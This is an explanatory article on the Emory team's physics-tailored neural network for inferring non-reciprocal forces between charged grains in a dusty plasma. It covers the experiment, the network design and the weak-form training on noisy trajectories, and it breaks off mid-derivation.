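# The physics-tailored neural network in the Emory dusty plasma study

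## What did the Emory team study, and why were the forces unknown?

In 2025 Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton, physicists at Emory University in Atlanta, published a method for working out the forces between small charged grains from recordings of their motion. The grains floated in a dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing small solid particles that pick up electric charge. The physicists tracked between 9 and 18 grains at a time in three dimensions and fitted a neural network, a kind of adjustable mathematical function, to the tracks. The fitted network gave estimates of how hard each grain pushes or pulls every other grain, how the surroundings act on each grain, and how much the gas slows it down. The network reproduced the grains' accelerations with a stated accuracy above 99%, and the estimated forces were inconsistent with common assumptions about how grains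 charge and how far their repulsion reaches.

The team posted its first preprint on 8 October 2023 and revised it in September 2024 and April 2025. The latest version is *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023). The September 2024 version, *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2024), describes the same five experiments. The journal PNAS published the paper on 31 July 2025, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Reveals Hidden Physics in Cosmic Dust*. News sites covered it again in April 2026, but they were describing the 2025 paper, not a newer experiment. In May 2026 the paper won the Cozzarelli Prize for mathematical and physical sciences, one of six that PNAS gives each year, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*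 (2026).

The project is older than the preprint. Burton is an experimentalist who studies dusty plasmas. Nemenman is a theorist who mainly studies collective motion in living things, such as the movement of cells around the body, and the plasma gave him a somewhat simpler system to start on, according to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*. Yu, then a doctoral student, ran the experiments with Burton and wrote all the code, which Abdelaleem, also a graduate student, reviewed. A talk at the American Physical Society's March 2021 meeting, *Extracting Dynamical laws in Dusty Plasmas using Machine Learning*, already described the aim of learning the forces from hundreds of tracked grains. By March 2023 the group had a working model, which it presented in *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*. According to Yu's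 2024 dissertation, *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning*, the work over six years began with a tracking system, then moved to the jitter of one or two grains around their resting points, and finally to many grains in motion.

### Charge, sheath and screening

A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have lost an electron, leaving free electrons and positive ions among the neutral atoms. Lightning and the solar wind are plasmas. Dusty plasmas occur in Saturn's rings and in the Earth's ionosphere. They can also form in wildfire smoke, where charged soot may interfere with firefighters' radio signals.

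Grains become charged because electrons and ions hit them. Electrons are far lighter than ions and, in a low-pressure laboratory plasma, much hotter. In the Emory chamber, the electrons have a temperature of 1 to 2 electronvolts (roughly 12,000 to 23,000 kelvin), while the ions and the gas stay below 500 kelvin. Electrons therefore hit an uncharged grain more often than ions do, and the grain becomes negative. *Multi-Particle Tracking in Complex Plasmas Using a Simplified and Compact U-Net* also attributes the negative charge to the electrons' high mobility. The negative charge then repels electrons and attracts ions until the two currents cancel and the charge levels off.

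The charge on the Emory grains settles at around 10,000 surplus electrons. In *3D tracking of particles in a dusty plasma by laser sheet tomography*, Yu and Burton (2023) put the range in the same kind of apparatus at 10,000 to 50,000. A grain's charge depends on the density and speed of the electrons and ions around it, so unlike its mass, its charge may change as it moves up or down.

The metal electrode at the bottom of the chamber also becomes negative, by 5 to 15 volts. In a thin layer just above it, called the plasma sheath, a strong electric field pushes negative charges up and pulls positive ions down. A grain sinks into the sheath until the upward push equals its weight, then floats about 4.2 millimetres above the metal. The team's largest spheres have a mass of 1.65 nanograms. A sphere of that mass with 10,000 electrons on it would need a field of about 10,000 volts per metre to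 hold it up, and proportionally less with more charge. The field gets stronger towards the electrode, and heavier grains float lower.

Grains of like charge repel each other, but more weakly in a plasma than in empty space. In a plasma at rest, positive ions gather around each negative grain and partly cancel its electric field farther away. Physicists call this effect screening and describe its reach with a screening length. In the standard formula, the electric potential one screening length from a grain is 37% of what it would be without the plasma, and at three screening lengths it is 5%. Two grains several screening lengths apart hardly interact, so the screening length is about as important as the charge for predicting their motion.

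### The ion wake and forces that do not match

In the sheath, the electric field that holds the grain up drives the positive ions downwards. They stream past the grain at more than 2 kilometres a second, a flow that Yu and colleagues compare to a river. The path of an ion that passes near a negatively charged grain bends towards it. Many of these ions miss the grain and converge a little way below, so a region of extra positive charge, called the ion wake, forms under every grain. *On the Wake Structure in Streaming Complex Plasmas* (2012) distinguishes the effect of ions that the grain absorbs, which leave the stream thinner behind it, from the effect of ions that the grain's field deflects, which build up the region of positive charge.

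Suppose one grain floats higher than another and a little to the side. The upper grain repels the lower one, while the positive wake beneath the upper grain attracts it. If the wake is near enough, the attraction is stronger. The upper grain is not attracted in the same way, because the lower grain's wake is even farther below it. The disturbance also doesn't travel far upstream. *Interaction between dust grains near a conducting wall* describes the ion flow as close to or above the speed of sound in the plasma, which confines the wake to a cone downstream, and by the usual view only grains inside that cone respond to it. So the lower grain may move towards the upper one while the upper one moves away.

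A force like this is non-reciprocal: the push of A on B is not equal and opposite to the push of B on A. The team explains it with two boats crossing a lake. Each boat's wake moves the other boat, and whether it draws it in or drives it off depends on whether they travel side by side or one behind the other. In the plasma, as Nemenman told Emory University, the leading grain attracts the trailing one and the trailing grain repels the leader. The leading grain is the upper one, which the ions reach first. (The comparison needs turning round a little, since boats move through still water and here the water moves past the boats.)

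In *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, Fruchart and Vitelli (2026) distinguish antagonistic interactions, with attraction one way and repulsion the other, from weak non-reciprocity, where both actions have the same sign but different strengths. Both can arise between the same two dust grains. If the grains differ slightly in height, they may repel each other unequally. At equal heights, neither lies under the other, so theory expects the horizontal forces to match again.

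Newton's third law still holds here. When a grain bends the path of an ion, the ion pulls on the grain as hard as the grain pulls on the ion. The ion then carries momentum away towards the electrode, so a sum over the grains alone leaves that momentum out. In *Statistical mechanics for non-reciprocal forces*, Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2014) explain that action and reaction between particles can fail to match when a medium out of equilibrium carries the force, but that the law holds for the particles and the medium together. Fruchart and Vitelli point out that a medium that merely fluctuates produces no lasting mismatch. Something has to drive the medium, and in the sheath the electric field does so by keeping the ions in motion.

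Still, for anyone who watches only the grains, the consequences are real. Fruchart and Vitelli illustrate them with two equal masses $m$ on a line at positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, subject to a friction coefficient $\gamma$ and joined by an imaginary spring that pulls with strength $k_{12}$ on the first and $k_{21}$ on the second. Adding the two equations of motion gives, for the midpoint $X$ between them,

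$$m\ddot X + \gamma \dot X = \tfrac{1}{2}(k_{12}-k_{21})(x_2-x_1).$$

With an ordinary spring, the two strengths are equal, so the right-hand side is zero and the pair cannot set itself in motion. If the strengths differ, the pair can start moving on its own, using energy from the medium.

Ivlev and colleagues found a related effect in simulated mixtures of two kinds of particle. The mixture kept heating up when nothing slowed the particles down and the mismatch between their forces on each other varied with distance, as it generally does with ion wakes. Physicists normally derive every force in a system from a single energy function. No such function exists here, so each direction of each interaction needs its own description.

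Theory had not supplied an accurate enough description of the forces. A real sheath is far from uniform, but the calculation in *Interaction between dust grains near a conducting wall* ignores how the plasma changes with height and treats the ions as a beam with a single speed, because a fuller treatment seemed impossible with pencil and paper. A magnetic field complicates the problem further.

Earlier experiments had mostly studied small motions, such as the vibrations of a crystal of grains or the random jitter of a pair. The Emory group had done the same in *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* (Yu, Cho and Burton, 2022), tracking one or two grains near their resting points and using machine learning to recover the coefficients of a linear model of that motion. According to Yu's dissertation, the accuracy was 50% better than that of conventional methods. A linear model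 works for small displacements, so it describes how the force changes near one separation but cannot give the force at other separations.

### The experiment

This required the grains to move about. The team ran the experiments in argon at 0.75 to 1.20 pascals across the five recordings, about a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A radio-frequency voltage on a 15-centimetre aluminium disc electrode ionised fewer than one atom in a million. Into this plasma the team shook spheres of melamine-formaldehyde, a hard plastic, with labelled diameters of 8.00, 9.46 and 12.8 micrometres. The team mixed sizes deliberately because it wanted a method that could handle grains that differ from one another.

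A few grains left in such a trap tend to arrange themselves in a regular pattern. If two of them always sit a millimetre apart, their motion gives no information about the force at half a millimetre. The team therefore put a neodymium magnet, 7.5 centimetres across, inside the electrode. Its field at the height of the grains is about 0.04 tesla, several hundred times the Earth's. The field deflects ions sideways when they come down at a slight slant, so the ion stream swirls and drags the grains round. Yu and Burton had filmed 15 grains over a similar magnet and measured about half a second per turn.

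The magnet alone was not enough to break up the grains' pattern, which usually survived and rotated as a whole when there were fewer than about nine grains. With nine or more, the grains wandered through a flat region of roughly 10 by 10 by 1 millimetres and passed one another at many different distances and heights.

The team tracked the grains in three dimensions with a single camera and a moving sheet of laser light. An oscillating mirror swept the horizontal sheet through about 4 millimetres of height 200 times a second, and a grain lit up only when the sheet passed through it. The camera looked down from above at 8,000 frames a second, so it took about 40 pictures during each sweep, one for every tenth of a millimetre. The bright spot's position in the picture gave the grain's horizontal position, and the picture in which it appeared gave the grain's height. The final resolution was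 50 micrometres horizontally and 100 vertically.

The camera stands about half a metre above the grains, so perspective makes a grain that bobs up and down also appear to shift sideways if it is away from the centre of the picture. In one test, Yu and Burton found false peaks in the horizontal motion at 3.3 and 4.5 cycles a second. Perspective would produce peaks at these frequencies, which differ from the true vertical frequency of 3.9 by about the horizontal frequency of 0.6. A geometrical correction removed them. Without it, a program that infers forces from the motion could have produced a false sideways force that depends on height. The sheet also reaches grains at different heights at slightly different moments, so a second correction uses interpolation to estimate all the positions at the same moment.

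One recording of 15 grains lasts 49.4 seconds, which at 200 sweeps a second gives nearly 10,000 positions for each grain. According to Yu and Burton, methods with several cameras could follow individual grains in dense clouds for only 30 to 50 frames. The long, unbroken tracks make it possible to look for a force law at all, but getting them meant tracking only a small number of grains.

### From positions to forces

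A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its inputs are measured quantities, such as the distance between two grains and their heights. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a force. Without the curves, the network would reduce to a straight-line formula. With enough units, it can come as close as one likes to any continuous function, so nobody has to guess beforehand whether a force falls off with the square of the distance or in some other way. Training is a form of curve fitting that begins with more or less random weights. A computer compares the output with the data, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the mismatch, makes the changes and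 repeats the process.

Fitting a curve that can take any shape requires a lot of data. ChatGPT's makers could draw on the text of the internet, but the Emory team had only a handful of recordings and needed a network that could learn something new from them. Nemenman told Emory University that it took more than a year of weekly meetings to find the right structure, which turned out to be fairly simple.

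The forces were hard to determine because the recordings give only the grains' positions. Accelerations can be calculated from how the positions change over time, and acceleration is force divided by mass (Newton's second law), but the mass and charge of each grain are unknown. The manufacturer's label gives only a typical diameter for a batch. The team set vertical forces aside because gravity and the sheath's field are about a hundred times stronger than all the others. Even so, the horizontal motion left far more unknowns than measurements. At any one moment, 15 grains have 30 horizontal accelerations, two for each grain. But there are 210 forces between grains, since each grain acts on 14 others and the forces two grains exert on each other need not match. The surroundings and drag also act on every grain, so infinitely many combinations of forces would fit a single snapshot.

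The grains' tracks also don't directly show whether the forces between them are non-reciprocal. If one grain accelerates more than another as they pass, an ion wake may be making the forces unequal, or the grain may simply be lighter, which is consistent with Newton's third law. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing the masses, but the only evidence of the floating grains' masses is their motion, which also depends on the unknown forces.

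## How is physical knowledge built into the network?

A single snapshot of 15 grains gives far fewer accelerations than there are unknown forces, but a recording contains nearly 10,000 snapshots. If one rule gives the force between two grains at every moment, each extra snapshot adds 30 measurements without adding a new rule to find. The team therefore decided beforehand which quantities each force can depend on, and used neural networks to learn how. Burton told Emory University that the network's structure had to follow the necessary rules and still leave room to infer unknown physics.

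The physical rules are built into how the networks are connected, so they hold whatever values the weights take during training. The networks need less data because they do not have to learn these rules from examples. But if a rule is wrong, more data will not correct it, and the mistake will appear as a poorer fit or as an error in one of the estimated forces.

### The equation of motion

The starting point is Newton's second law for horizontal motion. For grain $i$, the team assumes

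$$\ddot{\vec\rho}_i=-\gamma_i\,\dot{\vec\rho}_i+\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}+\sum_{j\ne i}f_{ij}\,\hat\rho_{ij}.$$

The vector $\vec\rho_i=(x_i,y_i)$ is the grain's position seen from above. One dot over it means velocity and two dots mean acceleration. The left-hand side is therefore the grain's acceleration, which comes from the camera recordings. The right-hand side adds up the effects of gas drag, the surroundings and the other grains.

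The sum runs over every other grain $j$. The separation vector $\vec\rho_{ij}=(x_i-x_j,\,y_i-y_j)$ points from $j$ to $i$. Its length $\rho_{ij}$ is the horizontal distance between the two grains, and $\hat\rho_{ij}$ is the unit vector in the same direction. $f_{ij}$ is how strongly $j$ acts on $i$. Grain $j$ pushes $i$ away when $f_{ij}$ is positive and pulls it closer when $f_{ij}$ is negative.

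The vector $\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}$ is the horizontal force that the surroundings exert on grain $i$. The drag coefficient $\gamma_i$ measures how quickly the gas slows the grain. With a coefficient of 1.2 per second, a grain moving at 10 millimetres per second loses speed at 12 millimetres per second squared.

All of these are reduced forces, meaning forces divided by the mass of the grain they act on. If $F_{ij}$ is the actual force of $j$ on $i$, then $f_{ij}=F_{ij}/m_i$. The team can compare reduced forces with measured accelerations without knowing any masses. But each reduced force still depends on the unknown mass of its grain, so two grains of different mass have different reduced forces even when they repel each other equally.

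A single number per direction is enough to describe the interaction because the ion wake sits directly below its grain. Seen from above, the two are at the same point, so the grain's repulsion and the wake's attraction act along the same horizontal line, and $f_{ij}$ is their net result.

Emory University mentions gravity as an example of an environmental force, but gravity has no horizontal component on a level electrode. The horizontal environmental force comes mainly from the electric field that keeps the grains near the middle of the trap and the push of the swirling ions. A steady gas current would also contribute, because the drag in a moving gas equals the drag in a still gas plus a push that depends only on the grain's position.

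The equation omits the direct force of the magnet on a moving charge because that force is negligible. A grain of 1.65 nanograms with 10,000 surplus electrons, circling 3 millimetres from the centre once every half second, moves at about 38 millimetres per second. A field of 0.04 tesla would accelerate it by about 0.0015 millimetres per second squared, while staying on the circle requires about 470. The magnet affects the grains by steering the ions, and the environmental force includes that effect.

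### The three networks

Nobody knows the formulas for $f_{ij}$, $\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}$ and $\gamma_i$, so a small neural network represents each one. The computer trains all three networks at once by comparing the right-hand side of the equation with the measured accelerations. Yu describes the outputs as position-dependent interaction forces, environmental forces and damping coefficients (another name for drag coefficients).

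| Network | Inputs | Layers between input and output | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Horizontal separation $\rho_{ij}$, heights $z_i$ and $z_j$, size identifiers $s_i$ and $s_j$ | Three, with 32 units each | $f_{ij}$ multiplied by $\rho_{ij}$ | 2,337 |
| Environmental | Position $x_i$, $y_i$, $z_i$ and size identifier $s_i$ | Three, with 16 units each | The $x$ and $y$ parts of $\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}$ | 658 |
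| Drag | Size identifier $s_i$ | Two, with 16 units each | $\gamma_i$ | 321 |

Forces depend on a grain's size and mass, so the networks need a size identifier, an input that distinguishes one grain from another. The masses are unknown, but heavier grains float lower in the sheath, so the team used each grain's average height over the whole recording, $s_i=\langle z_i\rangle$. In the 15-grain recording, two of the light grains averaged 0.234 and 0.232 millimetres above the reference level, and two of the heavy ones averaged 0.150 and 0.161 millimetres below it. A single height measurement has a resolution of only 0.1 millimetres, but averaging nearly 10,000 of them greatly reduces the random error.

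The current height $z_i$ describes the plasma at a grain's position, while the average height $s_i$ describes the grain itself. A grain in that recording typically strays about 0.12 millimetres from its average height, so a heavy grain on its way up can pass a light one on its way down. Both then have the same $z$ and the same plasma around them, but their charges and masses still differ.

The network needs no formula for converting average height into mass, because training can find any smooth relationship between the identifier and the forces. But the identifier must have a consistent meaning. The network assigns the same forces to two grains with the same average height in the same place, even if they differ in some other way, such as density. The identifier also applies to only one recording, since the same grain would float at a different height in a different plasma. If the tracking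 program confuses two grains, it also mixes up their averages. The team regards such mix-ups, more than computing time, as the main difficulty in extending the method to many grains.

The output of the interaction network is the force multiplied by the separation, $f_{ij}\rho_{ij}$. Repulsion rises very steeply as two grains approach, and a network fits a gentle curve more easily than a steep one. In the standard screened formula with a screening length of 0.42 millimetres, which the team fitted to one pair of grains, the force at 0.3 millimetres is about 30 times the force at 1 millimetre. Force multiplied by separation is only about 9 times as large. The choice also saves computing time. The program needs each force as a vector, and it can write

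$$\vec f_{ij}=\frac{(f_{ij}\rho_{ij})\,\vec\rho_{ij}}{\rho_{ij}^{2}},$$

where $\rho_{ij}^2$ is just the sum of the squared differences in $x$ and $y$. This avoids taking a square root for every force vector.

The environmental network has two outputs because it has to give the direction of a force as well as its strength. These outputs don't have to come from an energy function, unlike the force on a ball rolling in a bowl. The network needs this freedom because a grain that the swirling ions push around a full circle gains energy on each lap, whereas a force derived from an energy function would give it no net energy. In the simulation that the team wrote to test the method, the surroundings pull each grain towards the centre, slightly more strongly along one axis than the other, and also push it at right angles to that pull. The environmental network can represent a force of this form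 or a more complicated one.

The drag network is the most restricted. Each recording needs only one drag coefficient per grain, so for 15 grains the network's 321 parameters produce 15 numbers. A list of 15 adjustable numbers would have been simpler, but the network adds the expectation that grains with nearly equal average heights have nearly equal drag. It also gives the identifier a physical meaning, because the drag coefficient depends on a grain's diameter.

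### How much freedom the networks have

The parameter counts follow from the layout, since each unit has one weight per input plus a constant called a bias. The first layer of the interaction network has 32 × (5 + 1) = 192 parameters, the next two have 32 × (32 + 1) = 1,056 each, and the output has 33. These add up to 2,337, and the three networks together have 3,316, assuming every layer has biases.

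The 15-grain recording supplies far more measurements. It contains 9,880 sweeps, and smoothing the accelerations with a short averaging window removes 16 of these at the ends. The remaining sweeps give about 296,000 acceleration values across the 15 grains and two horizontal directions, or 89 for each parameter.

The ratio overstates the amount of independent data. Sweeps are 5 milliseconds apart, while the averaging window is 80 milliseconds long, so neighbouring values come from mostly the same positions. Using only windows that do not overlap would leave about 18,500 values, or between five and six per parameter. Even these are not fully independent, since a grain drifting left in one window will often still be drifting left in the next. A better test of whether there is enough data is whether the grains have passed one another at enough different distances and heights.

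Yu chose the sizes of the networks on practical grounds rather than from physics. He gave the interaction network three layers because that is typical, and did not tune the number. He first tried 64 units in each layer, then halved the number to save time and found no loss in performance. Other changes of this kind altered the fit score (which is 1 for a perfect fit) by about 0.001. He did require that the fixed curves inside the units of the interaction network's last layer not level off, because that would limit the force. A typing error put an unintended curve into the other two networks. Yu noticed it after training several models, found that the curve worked as well as the intended one, and kept it for consistency. It is reassuring that these details hardly matter, because a result that depended on them would be hard to interpret as physics.

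### What the choice of inputs imposes

The interaction network does not take the position of a pair of grains in the plane as an input. Moving a pair from the centre to the edge, or rotating it about a vertical axis, leaves the grains' separation unchanged, so the force between them keeps the same strength and its direction turns with the pair. Because of this symmetry under translation and rotation, every close pass provides evidence about the same force, wherever it happens.

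This symmetry is exact in the network but only approximate in the chamber, because the force between two grains depends on the plasma around them, which could vary from the centre to the edge. A large variation seems unlikely, since the grains stay within a region much smaller than the magnet and the electrode. The environmental network, by contrast, takes $x$ and $y$ as inputs because the trap pulls differently on a grain near its edge than on one in the middle.

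The team gave the network the height of each grain in a pair, rather than just their difference in height. In empty space the difference would be enough, but the plasma in the sheath changes with height. A pair with one grain 0.1 millimetres above the other can therefore interact differently near the electrode than farther up. With both heights, the network can learn any such change.

The model uses one interaction network for every pair of grains. Separate networks for each of the 210 directed pairs among 15 grains would not need the size identifiers, but would still have 2,273 parameters each. Their total of about 477,000 parameters would exceed the number of acceleration values in the recording. With a shared network, the number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of grains, and data from a close pass between two light grains can improve the estimated interaction between two other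 light grains that rarely meet. Sharing also makes the numbering of the grains irrelevant.

The computing work still grows with the number of pairs, and so roughly with the square of the number of grains. Ignoring distant pairs would make the work grow only in proportion to the number of grains, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat. The team fitted each of its five recordings separately because gas pressure and plasma conditions differed between them and neither is an input to the network.

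The program also calculates the force each neighbour exerts on a grain as though the other neighbours were absent, then adds these forces. The network's structure makes drag act opposite to the velocity, in proportion to the speed and equally strongly in every horizontal direction. Epstein drag, the standard theory for small spheres in a thin gas, supports this form.

The team's model has a separate term for each force, and the terms' separate inputs make it possible to tell the forces apart. An ordinary network could instead have taken the positions and horizontal velocities of all 15 grains and produced their 30 accelerations. With three layers of 32 units, it would have about 5,500 parameters, not many more than the team's model. But it would have to learn from the data that a close pass on the left of the trap follows the same law as one on the right, and that exchanging two identical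 grains changes nothing. It would also give only total accelerations. Even an accurate prediction of these totals would not reveal how hard one grain pushes another, which illustrates Yu's distinction between predicting future states and finding the mechanism behind them.

The network's structure leaves out several assumptions that a physicist might have added. It does not require grains to repel each other, the force to weaken with distance, or the screening length to be the same for all pairs, and it does not contain the standard formulas for a grain's charge. The team could therefore compare the learned forces with these assumptions, which would have been pointless if the network had contained them from the start.

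### How the two directions of a force can differ

The network also doesn't impose Newton's third law on the grains alone. A program could easily do so by calculating one force per pair, applying it to the two grains in opposite directions, and dividing by each grain's mass to get its acceleration. But this would rule out the unequal forces between grains that ion wakes cause.

The team's program instead uses the interaction network twice for each pair. If $g$ stands for the network, the two results are

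$$f_{ij}\rho_{ij}=g(\rho_{ij},z_i,z_j,s_i,s_j),\qquad f_{ji}\rho_{ij}=g(\rho_{ij},z_j,z_i,s_j,s_i).$$

The separation is the same, but the heights and identifiers change places. If a network has arbitrary weights, its two outputs need not match, so training can make them equal, unequal or even opposite in sign.

The one exception is a pair of grains with the same identifier and the same height. Exchanging them changes none of the inputs, so the outputs must be identical and the forces are equal and opposite, as physics also leads one to expect. If the heights are equal but the sizes differ, physics still predicts equal and opposite forces, but the network's structure does not guarantee them. The two reduced forces should then differ only by the ratio of the masses, and the team used this when it estimated the masses.

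### A prediction worked out by hand

An example with three grains and invented numbers shows how the parts combine. In millimetres, the grains' horizontal positions are (2.0, 1.0) for A, (2.3, 1.4) for B and (1.4, 1.8) for C, and their heights are 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05. A and B are light grains, each with an identifier of 0.23, while C is heavier and has an identifier of −0.05. A is moving at −10 millimetres per second along $x$ and 20 along $y$. The task is to predict A's acceleration.

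The separation vector from B to A is (−0.3, −0.4), with a length of 0.5. The inputs to the interaction network are therefore 0.5, 0.30, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.23. Suppose its output is 100. Dividing by the separation gives a reduced force of 200 millimetres per second squared, and the vector is

$$\frac{100\times(-0.3,\,-0.4)}{0.5^2}=(-120,\,-160).$$

The minus signs mean that B pushes A away. The vector from C to A is (0.6, −0.8), with a length of 1.0. If the network's output for this pair is 30, the contribution is (18, −24).

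Next, the environmental network takes A's position, height and identifier. Suppose it gives (−160, 70), the sum of a pull of (−100, −50) towards the centre of the trap and a swirl of (−60, 120) at right angles to that pull. The network would give only the sum. Finally, suppose the drag network gives a coefficient of 1.2 per second for A's identifier. Multiplying the velocity by −1.2 gives (12, −24).

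| Contribution to A's acceleration (mm/s²) | Along $x$ | Along $y$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Action of B | −120 | −160 |
| Action of C | 18 | −24 |
| Surroundings | −160 | 70 |
| Drag | 12 | −24 |
| Total | −250 | −138 |

If A's track gave (−240, −145) instead, the computer would adjust the weights of all three networks slightly during training. The same weights also have to fit the other grains and moments, so an adjustment that improves the fit for A at this moment but worsens it overall for the rest will not last.

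For the action of A on B, the heights swap, and the inputs are 0.5, 0.15, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.23. Suppose the output is now 50. The separation vector also reverses, so the contribution to B's acceleration is (60, 80), half as strong as the action of B on A. One would expect this difference from A's ion wake, since B floats lower. It cannot come from their masses, because A and B have the same identifier. The comparison is less direct for C. If C were 2.5 times as heavy as A, reciprocal forces would still give different reduced forces, such as 30 on A and 12 on C.

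### What the model leaves out

The model adds forces pair by pair, which excludes three-body forces, in which one grain changes how two others interact. A third grain could do this by taking up electrons, which alters its neighbours' charges, or by disturbing the stream of ions that forms their wakes. The conference abstract *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning* reports that the model fails in certain regimes where such many-body interactions govern the force. Yu expects the pairwise assumption to fail in systems of thousands of grains, where the grains' total charge is no longer negligible compared with that of the free electrons and ions.

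A three-body term would take more computation and data to learn than a pair force. It would need nine inputs instead of five: three separations, three heights and three identifiers. In a 15-grain recording, each grain has 91 different pairs of neighbours, so the program would have to evaluate 1,365 three-body terms at each moment, compared with 210 pair forces. The recordings would also have to include enough close encounters between three grains.

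The model also leaves out horizontal forces at right angles to the line between two grains. None should arise if each wake lies exactly below its grain. But the magnetic field gives the ions a sideways motion, which could shift a wake slightly to one side, so that it pulls a neighbour partly sideways. The model could not represent the sideways part of that pull, because it describes the force between two grains with a single number along the line between them.

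The network also assumes that the forces depend only on where the grains are now and how fast they are moving, not on their past motion. This is a very good approximation for the wake, because ions moving at 2 kilometres per second cross a millimetre in half a microsecond, while the recorded positions are 5 milliseconds apart. A grain's charge adjusts more slowly after a change of height, in about a millisecond according to numerical calculations, though the team has not measured this. The delay can set off vertical oscillations at low pressure, but it is still short compared with the timescale of the horizontal motion.

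The model contains no vertical forces. It takes the grains' heights from the recordings as inputs, so it cannot predict a grain's full path unless something else supplies its future heights. In the team's simulation, a typical grain bobs up and down about 25 times a second. The scanner would record only eight positions per cycle, and the averaging window would cover two cycles, which would smooth away most of the vertical acceleration. Yu suggests that a faster camera, with 500 sweeps a second, could make it possible to infer the vertical forces as well.

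| Part of the model | Assumed beforehand | Learned from the recordings | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces between grains | They act along the horizontal line between two grains, depend only on separation, heights and size identifiers, and add up pair by pair | Whether they attract or repel, how strong they are, and how the two directions differ | Three-body forces and sideways forces |
| Surroundings | The force depends only on a grain's position and size identifier | Its strength and direction at each place, including any swirl | Changes in the plasma during a recording |
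| Drag | It opposes the motion and is proportional to speed | One coefficient for each size identifier | Any change of the coefficient with height or speed |
| Differences between grains | Average height stands for size | How the forces vary with average height | Differences between grains with the same average height |
| Time | Present positions and velocities determine the horizontal forces | Nothing | Dependence on the past |
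| Vertical motion | The measured heights are correct | How the horizontal forces change with height | Vertical forces |

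## How is the network trained on noisy trajectories?

Training compares the networks' predictions with accelerations calculated from the recorded positions. This requires differentiating the positions twice, first to get velocity and then to get acceleration, which greatly magnifies any tracking error.

### How tracking errors grow

The simplest estimate of acceleration uses three consecutive positions, separated by a time step $\Delta$:

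$$a\approx\frac{x_{1}-2x_{0}+x_{-1}}{\Delta^2}.$$

At 200 sweeps a second, $\Delta$ is 0.005 seconds, so dividing by $\Delta^2$ multiplies everything by 40,000. If one position is wrong by 0.005 millimetres, the three estimates that use it are wrong by 200, −400 and 200 millimetres per second squared. If every position has an independent random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.005 millimetres, the typical error in the acceleration is

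$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1^2}}{\Delta^2}=\frac{0.005\times 2.45}{0.000025}\approx 490\ \text{mm/s}^2.$$

A grain circling 3 millimetres from the centre twice a second accelerates at about 470 mm/s², so the noise would be as large as the signal.

Yu and colleagues used an error of 0.005 millimetres when they simulated the experiment. This is a tenth of the recordings' stated horizontal resolution, which is about one camera pixel. The tracking program can locate a grain to within less than a pixel because the grain's image covers about two pixels and the program calculates the centre of its brightness. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* reports a remaining error of about 0.004 millimetres horizontally and 0.016 vertically for a similar camera system. Yu, Cho and Burton checked this by filming bright dots moving across a screen along programmed paths.

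The position errors include a bias called pixel-locking, in which the calculated centre falls too often near a whole-pixel position. A statistical correction removes only part of this bias. A grain moving at 38 millimetres per second crosses nearly four pixels between sweeps, so its remaining errors should vary almost at random from one position to the next. A slow grain's errors may persist for several sweeps, which makes the assumption of independent errors less accurate.

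### Moving the derivatives off the data

The team avoided differentiating the positions by using the weak form, which compares forces and accelerations averaged over a short time window. The method requires a smooth weight $w(t)$ that is largest in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends.

Take one horizontal coordinate $x$ of a grain, in a window of length $T$ centred on $t=0$. Multiplying the acceleration by the weight and integrating by parts gives

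$$\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} w\,\ddot x\,dt=\Big[w\,\dot x\Big]_{-T/2}^{T/2}-\int_{-T/2}^{T/2}\dot w\,\dot x\,dt.$$

The term in brackets is zero because the weight is zero at both ends. A second integration by parts gives

$$-\int_{-T/2}^{T/2}\dot w\,\dot x\,dt=-\Big[\dot w\,x\Big]_{-T/2}^{T/2}+\int_{-T/2}^{T/2}\ddot w\,x\,dt.$$

If the slope of the weight is also zero at both ends, the new bracket vanishes too, leaving

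$$\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} w\,\ddot x\,dt=\int_{-T/2}^{T/2}\ddot w\,x\,dt.$$

The left-hand side is the average acceleration. The right-hand side contains the measured positions themselves, and the only derivative is that of the weight, which has an exact formula. The team's weight is

$$w(t)=\frac{30}{T^5}\left(t^2-\frac{T^2}{4}\right)^2,\qquad \ddot w(t)=\frac{30}{T^5}\left(12t^2-T^2\right).$$

The window is 16 time steps long, so $T$ is 0.08 seconds. The factor $30/T^5$ makes the area under the weight equal to 1, as an average requires. The weight's second derivative is negative in the middle of the window and positive near the ends, so the integral subtracts the middle positions from the outer ones, much as the three-point formula does, but with 17 positions. The program calculates the integral as a weighted sum using Simpson's rule, a standard method of numerical integration.

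Drag depends on velocity, so it needs only one integration by parts. The equation that the networks have to satisfy becomes

$$\int w\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}f_{ij}\hat\rho_{ij}+\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}\Big)dt+\gamma_i\int\dot w\,\vec\rho_i\,dt=\int\ddot w\,\vec\rho_i\,dt.$$

Integration by parts removes every derivative of the data because the velocity appears only once, multiplied by a constant. *Using Noisy or Incomplete Data to Discover Models of Spatiotemporal Dynamics* (2019) points out that some derivatives can remain when a model has nonlinear terms. If the drag coefficient changed with a grain's height, for example, integration by parts would leave a term containing the grain's vertical velocity.

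### How much noise remains

For independent position errors, the noise in the averaged acceleration is

$$\sigma\Delta\sqrt{\sum_k (S_k\,\ddot w_k)^2}\approx 5.3\ \text{mm/s}^2,$$

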